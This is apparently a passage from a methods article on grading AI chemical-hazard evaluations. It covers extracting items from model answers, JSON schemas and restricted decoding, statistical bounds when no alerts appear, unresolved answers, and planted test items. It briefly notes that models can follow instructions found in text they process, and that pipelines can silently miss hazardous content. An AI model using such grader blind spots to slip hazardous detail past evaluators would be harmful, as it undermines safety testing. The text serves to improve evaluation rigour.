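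Another way to divide the work is to have a model write the rules. *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025) tested ChatGPT on finding references to principles of law in legal texts. ChatGPT produced suitable search patterns but struggled to apply them, and human annotators were far more accurate than either ChatGPT or the patterns. A team could have a model draft patterns from harmless sample answers, correct them by hand and then run them on the confidential ones. The model would never see hazardous text, so it could not refuse to process it or follow instructions in it. The patterns would still miss phrasing absent from the samples, so the team would need to check them against a hand-read sample of the real answers.

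## Would asking for a structured answer remove the need for extraction?

A tester could skip much of the work described so far by having the tested model fill in a form, with one field for the product, one for the solvent and so on. A program could then send each field to the right tool. The tester would not have to search for items, and binding would be easier, but the contents of the fields would still need conversion and checking. Using a form also changes what the test measures, because a model may give different details in a form than in prose, or refuse more or less often.

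### How a schema constrains an answer

A schema lists the fields of an answer and the type of value that each can hold. This simplified one would suit a harmless synthesis:

```
product:        text
reactants:      list of {name: text, grams: number or null}
solvent:        text or null
temperature_c:  number or null
steps:          list of text
```

For the sodium acetylsalicylate procedure shown earlier, a model might return:

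```
{"product": "sodium acetylsalicylate",
 "reactants": [{"name": "aspirin", "grams": 1.8},
               {"name": "sodium bicarbonate", "grams": 0.84}],
 "solvent": "water",
 "temperature_c": null,
 "steps": ["Stir until the fizzing stops.", "Filter.", "Evaporate."]}
```

With a structured answer, a program can match 1.8 g to aspirin without interpreting a sentence, but it still has to convert "aspirin" into a molecular structure. The schema could require a SMILES string or a list of atoms and bonds, as in MolJSON, but then the tested model would do the conversion, and any notation mistakes it made would look like chemistry errors.

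The original procedure also included rinsing the filter with ethanol, but this schema has no field for a rinse. The model can either leave the ethanol out or mention it under "steps", where the grader again has to extract it from prose.

Testers can enforce a schema in two ways. One is to describe it in the prompt, which the model may ignore. The other is restricted decoding, which acts on each token as the model writes. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest. With invented numbers for the token after `"grams":`, this looks as follows:

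| | `"` | `1` | `null` |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's own probabilities | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| after the restriction | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The decoder blocks the quotation mark that would begin a text value such as "a spoonful", so the model has to write a number or null.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, says a schema must mark every field as required and forbid extra fields. The model returns a value for every field, so a schema can make a field optional only by allowing null. OpenAI also warns that a model may make up values if the input doesn't fit the schema.

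### Does a required format make answers worse?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B reasoned worse when they had to answer in a set format. On classification tasks, though, restricted formats did as well as prose or better. One cause of the worse reasoning was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning in its JSON, so the reasoning could not help.

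Some of the losses were probably parsing failures. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school arithmetic fell from 86.5% in prose to 23.4% in JSON with a schema, but about 60% of its JSON answers to those problems did not parse. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing was not the main cause overall. Their argument is well supported for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, where almost all of the model's JSON parsed and its score still dropped by 38 points.

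In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that develops structured generation, Kurt traced that drop to the prompt. The JSON prompt he examined included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% with a restricted format and 73% without one. Kurt also rescored one set of saved prose answers with three parsers and got 35%, 57% and 61%, so in his reruns the choice of parser changed the score more than the format did.

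Those models are now old, but measurements from 2026 still conflict. Verma tested three small open models on 200 school arithmetic problems. Asking for JSON changed their scores by between −3.4 and +5.7 percentage points. Restricting the decoder then lowered the score of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3. He attributes the loss to the decoder restriction rather than the request for JSON.

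Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Format Tax*. They compared six open models across three reasoning tasks and four formats, for a total of 72 combinations. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect already appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format.

Both studies include Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and its results suggest that the difficulty of the task explains much of the conflict. The table shows the change from free prose in percentage points:

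| Task | Study | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| school arithmetic | Verma | +4.2 | +3.0 |
| competition mathematics | Lee and colleagues | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| graduate-level science | Lee and colleagues | −7.6 | −10.3 |
| logic puzzles | Lee and colleagues | −8.3 | −10.4 |

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, offers a possible explanation for this pattern. Requiring a format lowers accuracy only a little when the task is easy for the model, but much more when the task is near the limit of its ability. On hard math problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both prose and JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% in prose to 34.3% in JSON. When a prose prompt asked for the same details as the JSON schema, GPT-4o-mini still scored 53.7%, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

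The size of the schema also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test but gained about one point when Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON on problems from the same collection. Their schema had two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. Fan's also included the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Many of Haiku's answers in Fan's test were cut off by the token limit.

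Structure can also help. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a structured intermediate summary raised Qwen3.5-27B's F1 score on a causal reasoning task from 77.5 to 86.5, while a two-turn prose version scored 67.6.

A strong model probably loses little accuracy when asked to fill in a short schema. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or none when the prompt asked for a format. But Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in Fan's JSON condition. All of these tasks have a single correct answer, so the results don't show how many steps or ingredients a model would leave out of a long procedure. A tester can measure that by making the same harmless requests with and without the schema.

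### Valid output with the wrong content

Restricted decoding guarantees the form of a complete answer, but the content can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, describes this worrying result as "wrong answer, valid schema".

Verma measured this with tool calls, in which a model calls a function by writing its name and inputs in JSON. He used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and inputs. Some requests in the benchmark fit none of the available functions, so the model should make no call.

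| Model | Valid calls, without → with schema | Correct calls, without → with schema | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |

Qwen3-8B's small gain probably came from fixing the format of calls that were otherwise right. The schema did not help the two models that already wrote valid JSON, although almost half their calls were wrong. Leading models should choose functions better than these small ones, but a schema can't rule out a wrong value that has the same type as the right one.

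As the last column shows, Mistral 7B called a function in 54% of the cases where none fitted. A model that tends to fill whatever slot it has may do the same with other forms, for example by naming a solvent for a step that needs none.

Output can also be valid but contain no answer. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, another structured format, its score fell by 59 points because it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A control-list matcher would find nothing to match in a field like that.

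### Why the form of the request matters in a hazard test

The wording of a request can change whether a model answers. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), a chemistry benchmark published in August, asked 11 models how to make 282 compounds that ranged from harmless to banned. It gave each compound as a common name, a SMILES string, an InChI and, for all but one, a CAS number. Refusal rates varied with the notation, by about 15 percentage points for one category of compounds, but no notation consistently drew the most refusals.

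That experiment varied how the question named the molecule, so it is only indirect evidence about the format of the answer. But the molecule itself stayed the same, as it would if a tester asked for a form instead of prose. A refusal rate measured with forms may therefore not hold for ordinary conversations.

The schema can cause refusals by itself. When a required format makes answers worse, the usual remedy is to add a field for reasoning before the answer. But Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. The tester would then record a refusal that had nothing to do with the chemistry. Claude's separate thinking text avoids this problem because the schema restricts only the final answer. But changing how much a model thinks can also change its refusal rate. In onepot-Bench 0, more reasoning effort raised the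 refusal rate on controlled compounds by about 14 points for one model and lowered it by about seven for another.

The grader's program also has to record refusals correctly. Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema but returns it with the status code of a successful request, and OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. A program that reads only the expected fields could record a refusal as an empty list. Some responses in onepot-Bench 0 refused only after revealing part of the chemistry. If the answer had to be in JSON, such a response might stop partway through and fail to parse, so the grader should always keep the raw text.

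Required fields can draw out details that the model would not have volunteered. In prose, it might write "warm the mixture gently", but a temperature field prompts it to give a number. The model may know the right number and have simply left it out of the prose. It may also invent one, as models without tools did for nearly all the technical quantities in the test by Ali and colleagues. Either way, by including the field, the tester has told the model that the temperature matters, and a beginner might not have thought to ask about it.

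Allowing null makes invented values less likely, but a null temperature could mean that the step needs no heating, that the model had no value to give, or that it withheld one. A second field with those three options would show which applies. The schema may also have no field for a warning or an alternative route, as with the ethanol rinse, so it needs the same free-text field as an extractor's form.

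### Three ways to design the test

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| structured answer only | what the model enters in the tester's form | the form can add, remove or block content |
| prose only | what a user would normally receive | every item needs extraction |
| prose, then a structured summary by the same model | the same prose, plus the model's own list of what is in it | the summary may omit or add items, or the model may refuse to write it |

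In the third design, the tester should save the prose before mentioning a summary. Lee and colleagues did this by making two separate requests and leaving format out of the first. For their open models, this significantly improved accuracy over a single structured answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Fan also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models reason first and format afterwards, but he announced both stages in one prompt. In a hazard test, announcing the formatting stage in advance could change what the prose contains.

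These results make the third design the best default. The grader still scores the prose, and the summary gives the extractor a second list to compare with its own. This design requires one more request per answer and still needs a separate extractor, because a model that overlooks an ingredient in its own text will leave it out of the summary. A structured-only run is a useful additional test of how much detail a model can supply when a knowledgeable person asks for it.

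### Using disagreements between prose and summary

If the summary doesn't match the prose, the type of mismatch determines what the grader should do:

| Prose | Summary | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "rinse with ethanol" | no ethanol | keep ethanol; count an omission by the summary |
| "the usual alcohol" | ethanol | check ethanol; label it "supplied on request" |
| "20 mL of ethanol" | 20 mL of methanol | check both; mark the conflict for review |
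| no solvent mentioned | ethanol | check ethanol; keep it out of the score for the prose |
| full procedure | refusal | grade the prose; record the refusal separately |

In the second row, the tested model itself replaces "the usual alcohol" with "ethanol", so that knowledge comes from the model rather than the extractor, and a user could have obtained it with a follow-up question. The grader should still count it separately because it wasn't in the original answer.

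Agreement between the structured answer and the claims extracted from the prose suggests that the extractor read the prose accurately. It is only weak evidence that the chemistry is right, as is agreement between a name and a SMILES string from the same model.

The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose a separate extractor finds 40 items in a set of prose answers, and the summaries list 36 items that are in the prose, with 32 on both lists. Together they cover 44 items. The summaries caught 32 of the extractor's 40, or 80%. If they caught the same share of all items, the total would be 36 / 0.8 = 45, which leaves one item that neither list contains. The true number is probably higher, because the two lists are likely to miss some of the same items for the same reasons.

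## What does a clean tool report show when extraction is imperfect?

Suppose an evaluation runs 300 answers through an extractor and a control-list matcher, and the matcher raises no alerts. The tested model may never name a listed chemical, it may name one too rarely for any to appear in 300 answers, or the extractor may have missed the ones it named. An evaluator can quantify the last two possibilities.

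### What no alerts in 300 answers rules out

Drug trials that record no side effects raise the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, warns that a lack of recorded side effects doesn't prove a drug safe. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they studied.

If a tool raises no alerts on 300 independent answers from a model, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's alert rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no alerts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be smaller. The "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of answers. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 1.5%.

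This bound applies to alerts, and some hazards produce none. Suppose the extractor locates 90% of the listed chemicals, converts 85% of those correctly, and the tool recognises 80% of the converted ones:

```
sensitivity:         0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612
bound on true rate:  1% / 0.612 = 1.6%
```

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that lead to an alert. At 61.2%, a model that names a listed chemical in 1.6% of its answers would produce alerts in only about 1% of them. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

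| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| the 300 answers are independent | ten near-identical answers to each of 30 prompts may be worth only 30 answers, which raises the bound on alerts to about 10% |
| a hazardous answer contains one listed chemical | with two chemicals and independent errors, sensitivity rises to 85% |
| the three rates hold for listed chemicals | if the extractor locates only half of them, sensitivity falls to 34% and the bound rises to 2.9% |
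| the evaluator knows the rates exactly | if the 61% comes from a test on 100 items, the true figure could be 51%, which gives a bound of 2.0% |
| every loss is silent | if the extractor records a failed conversion, the answer is unresolved and doesn't belong among the clean ones |

This kind of correction doesn't help if the extractor finds nothing. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) scored 50 outputs from a small model that classifies security logs. Their first parser searched for the label `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model wrote "Threat Type", so the parser skipped every threat classification without an error and the model scored 0%. With zero successes in 50, the rule of three would put the model's accuracy below about 6%. A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same outputs. Both parsers could read the severity label, and the severity score was 58% with each, so the parser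 caused the difference in threat scores. An evaluator who gets exactly zero should read a few raw answers before calculating anything.

The tool can also report that it had nothing to check. In the genome design system by Ali and colleagues, the biosecurity screen reads only certain declared fields. If these contain nothing it can screen, the screen returns "unassessed", marks the result as not a clearance and lists the fields to fill in. Any laboratory protocol the system then issues carries the same mark.

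If the tool does raise alerts, the evaluator also has to allow for false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for judges that works equally well here:

```
true rate = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)
```

With alerts in 10% of answers, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 61.2%, the estimated true rate is 13.5%. Errors can also push a result up. If a judge raises false alarms on 30% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have a reported rate of 30%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends this kind of correction to judges whose error rates differ between kinds of output. An extractor will often need that extension because it may handle DNA strings much better than vague references to chemicals.

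### How unresolved answers widen the result

Suppose a second evaluation has 200 answers, of which the tool flagged 10 and cleared 150. The other 40 are unresolved.

| Treatment of the 40 unresolved answers | Rate |
|---|---|
| none contains a match | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| all contain a match | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| left out | 10 of 160 (6.25%) |

The report should give a range from 5% to 25%. The 6.25% figure is misleading because it holds only if the unresolved answers resemble the others, and they may be unresolved because they were longer or more detailed. Human review narrows the range. If a chemist reads 20 of the 40 unresolved answers and finds matches in four, the rate lies between 7% and 17%. This range reflects only the uncertainty from unresolved answers, and silent losses and sampling error add more.

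The same applies to a report with no alerts. If 30 of the 300 answers in the first example were unresolved, up to 10% of the sample could contain a listed chemical, and the 1% bound would no longer hold.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case. On one task, the parser could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because the benchmark drops unreadable answers, the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gave 0.2%. When the researchers standardised the prompt, settings and extraction and ran the model again, it scored 70.9%. Readers given a range of 0.2% to 100% could have seen that the pipeline needed repair, though they would have learned nothing about the model.

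In another audited benchmark, the same rule had raised the scores of nine of ten models. Giving unreadable answers the worst possible value lowered those nine scores by a median of 55.9 points.

### Reading a sample by hand

The calculations above depend on how much the extractor misses. The most direct way to measure this is to have a person list every item in a random sample of answers without seeing the extractor's list. The sample has to include answers in which the extractor found nothing, because it may have missed every item in them.

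By the rule of three, if a reviewer reads 100 clean answers and finds nothing missing, up to 3% of all clean answers could still contain a missed item. The reviewer should also count items the extractor got wrong. In the hand check of 500 answers for *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, the parser had a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

A hand-read sample can also correct the overall result. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a language model to extract answers and then applies prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method measures the extractor's average error on the sample and adds it to the result for all the answers. Suppose an extractor's output produces matches in 10% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it produces 18 matches and a chemist finds 26. The extractor's rate on the sample is four percentage points too low, so the corrected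 estimate for the full set is 14%. The correction doesn't show which unread answers contain chemicals the extractor missed.

### Planting harmless items

Real hazards may be so rare that a hand-read sample contains few or none. An evaluator can plant harmless items in copies of real answers and count how many the tool flags. For example, the evaluator could add "rinse the flask with 2-propanol" to copies of 50 answers and put 2-propanol on a dummy control list. This tests every stage, including the tool. If 38 of the 50 copies produce an alert, sensitivity is 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%.

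Software engineers have tested inspections in a similar way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which professionals inspected four documents, each containing 15 to 29 known defects. The defects were real mistakes from the documents' history that the experimenters had put back.

Planted chemicals should be realistic. A well-known name in a neat sentence is easy to extract, so a test made only of such sentences will overstate sensitivity. The evaluator can copy the wording of real answers, including vague phrases such as "the usual alcohol", and put some items in tables or near the end of long answers. The team can rerun the test on the same planted answers after every change to the extractor.

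### Comparing two extractors

The overlap between two lists gives another estimate, as it did for the prose and summaries in the previous section. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes how biologists count animals the same way.

Suppose one extractor finds 40 items and another finds 36, with 30 on both lists. The same reasoning as before gives a total of 40 × 36 / 30 = 48. The two lists together contain 46 items, so about two are missing from both.

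Shared blind spots can make this estimate far too low, as in this invented case with the same totals:

| Items | First extractor | Second extractor | Both | Estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plainly named | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| vague references | 12 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 48 |
| all together | 40 | 36 | 30 | 48 | 76 |

The extractors agree so often on the 28 easy items that both appear nearly complete, although the first found only a quarter of the vague references. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns of this error when two people search for the same set of papers. Estimating each kind of item separately corrects the error in the example, but the estimate for vague references depends on just two items that both extractors found. If they had both found three, the estimate would fall from 48 to 32. Comparing the lists also can't reveal a kind of item that neither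 extractor can find.

Other errors, such as false matches, make the estimate too high. Takamatsu's team tested the method on a large computer-checked proof, for which they had an almost complete index of which statements use which others. They compared the index with the results of two text-search programs, and the estimates were 14% and 22% too high because the programs had returned false matches. A false match lengthens one list and rarely appears on the other, so a person should remove them before making the estimate.

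The estimate also rises if the extractors specialise. If one finds only CAS numbers and the other only names, their lists will barely overlap when answers give just a number or just a name. Both extractors should therefore look for every kind of item, preferably by different methods.

Planted items are the best default for measuring sensitivity, because the evaluator knows exactly what went in. Evaluators still need to read a sample by hand to find the kinds of loss that nobody thought to plant. Comparing two extractors takes the least work and is useful as a warning, but it isn't enough to support a claim that a model is safe.

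### What a test set should contain

The test answers should come from the models the evaluation will grade, because an extractor that works on one model's prose may fail on another's. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the search pattern failed on 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers to one set of school science questions, but on none of EuroLLM 9B's. The failure rate also depends on the task. For Apertus 70B, it rose from 0.1% on those questions to 21.2% on graduate-level ones.

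For hazard evaluations, the set should include unusual formats, such as tables, sequences split across lines, code without fences, and answers that correct themselves. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) asked models to reply with either codes or written labels. On one dataset, a Llama model gave an invalid reply in 14.0% of test cases when it used codes and 8.2% when it used labels. On another dataset, codes caused fewer failures than labels. A Qwen model's rates were close to zero throughout, so a test on Qwen alone would have missed the problem.

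The test set should include some answers with nothing to extract, such as refusals, general safety advice and text with words that look like sequences. Without them, the evaluator can't tell how often the extractor invents an item.

Accuracy on the answers used for development will overstate accuracy on later answers, as it did for Seek & Blastn, because the developers keep changing the rules until they work on the development answers. The team should set some answers aside until the extractor is finished. If the developers then fix the errors they find there, those answers become development data, and the next test needs new ones.

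### Does the error change the grade?

An extractor can have high item accuracy and still miss the items that matter most. Suppose 100 answers contain ten chemicals each, and 20 of the answers include one listed chemical. Two extractors each miss 20 of the 1,000 chemicals, so both have 98% recall. The first misses 20 mentions of water, and the evaluation correctly reports matches in 20% of answers. The second misses the 20 listed chemicals, so the evaluation reports no matches.

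A useful test is to grade the same answers twice, once with the extracted items and once with a person's list, and count the verdicts that change. If making a full list by hand is too expensive, a second extractor can show how sensitive the grade is to extraction. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) checked this sensitivity after models ranked differently in Korean and English. It rescored the Korean answers with improved extraction and concluded that extraction errors were unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

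A stricter parser gives a less complete test because it can leave some cases unclassified. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studies how the majority answer changes when copies of a model debate a question. Of the 1,620 debates, a stricter parser could classify only 957, and it changed the classification of 55 of those (5.7%). The comparison therefore left out 663 debates, including many of those in which the choice of parser probably mattered most.

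### What published evaluations disclose

Some recent reports on dangerous capabilities mention extraction problems, usually in a sentence or two. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an extraction problem that affected three multiple-choice biology tests. The prompt asked for `ANSWER: $LETTERS`, where `$LETTERS` stood for the chosen options. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the parser treated their otherwise clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's answers before scoring to avoid underestimating what the models could do.

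That is good practice, but the description of the fix omits how many answers it changed. The effect could have been large. When four models misread a similar placeholder in one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, they scored up to 90.9 points lower than comparable models.

Reflection AI also discloses that cut-off or unreadable answers don't count as refusals, which keeps the refusal rate accurate. Answers cut off before a result get no credit. This makes a model look less capable, which in this kind of test means safer, so readers would also need to know how many answers were cut off for being too long.

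Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that two models, including the one under assessment, occasionally gave badly formatted multiple-choice answers in the chemical and biological tests, so Meta added a language model to extract the final choices before scoring. The report gives no error rate where it describes this step. On three of the tests, Meta's model scored within two points of the human experts, so a small extraction error could have changed whether it scored above or below them. The statistical uncertainty in those scores was larger, though, at about six to eight points either way.

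In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks that involve writing code. They corrected scores for refusals and marked results as low-confidence if a model refused at least half the attempts. They also disclosed that they had fixed simple syntax errors in the human experts' code before scoring it. Readers need to know about such repairs because they affect the comparison between people and models.

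The most complete extraction figures come from outside hazard testing. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* defines what counts as unextractable, reports that 101,977 of 102,048 answers received a valid score, and breaks the rate down by model and benchmark. However, it counts refusals as unextractable, and a hazard evaluation would have to count them separately.

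Existing reporting standards only partly cover this step. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological evaluations. They cover the answer format, the scoring method and how well an automated grader agrees with people. None specifically requires reports to state how many answers the extractor failed to read, although a general requirement to disclose scoring details that could affect the results might include it.

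An evaluation report could describe its extractor in half a page by giving:

- the extractor's version, and its rules or prompt
- its recall and precision on answers that the developers had not used, for each type of content and each tested model
- the number of answers that were flagged, clean, unresolved, refused or cut off
- how unresolved answers count in the main result, and the range if they counted the other way
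- any repairs to the answers before scoring, and how many answers they changed
- how many verdicts changed when a person's list replaced the extractor's

The team should also keep the raw answers for rescoring. If some of these details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report.
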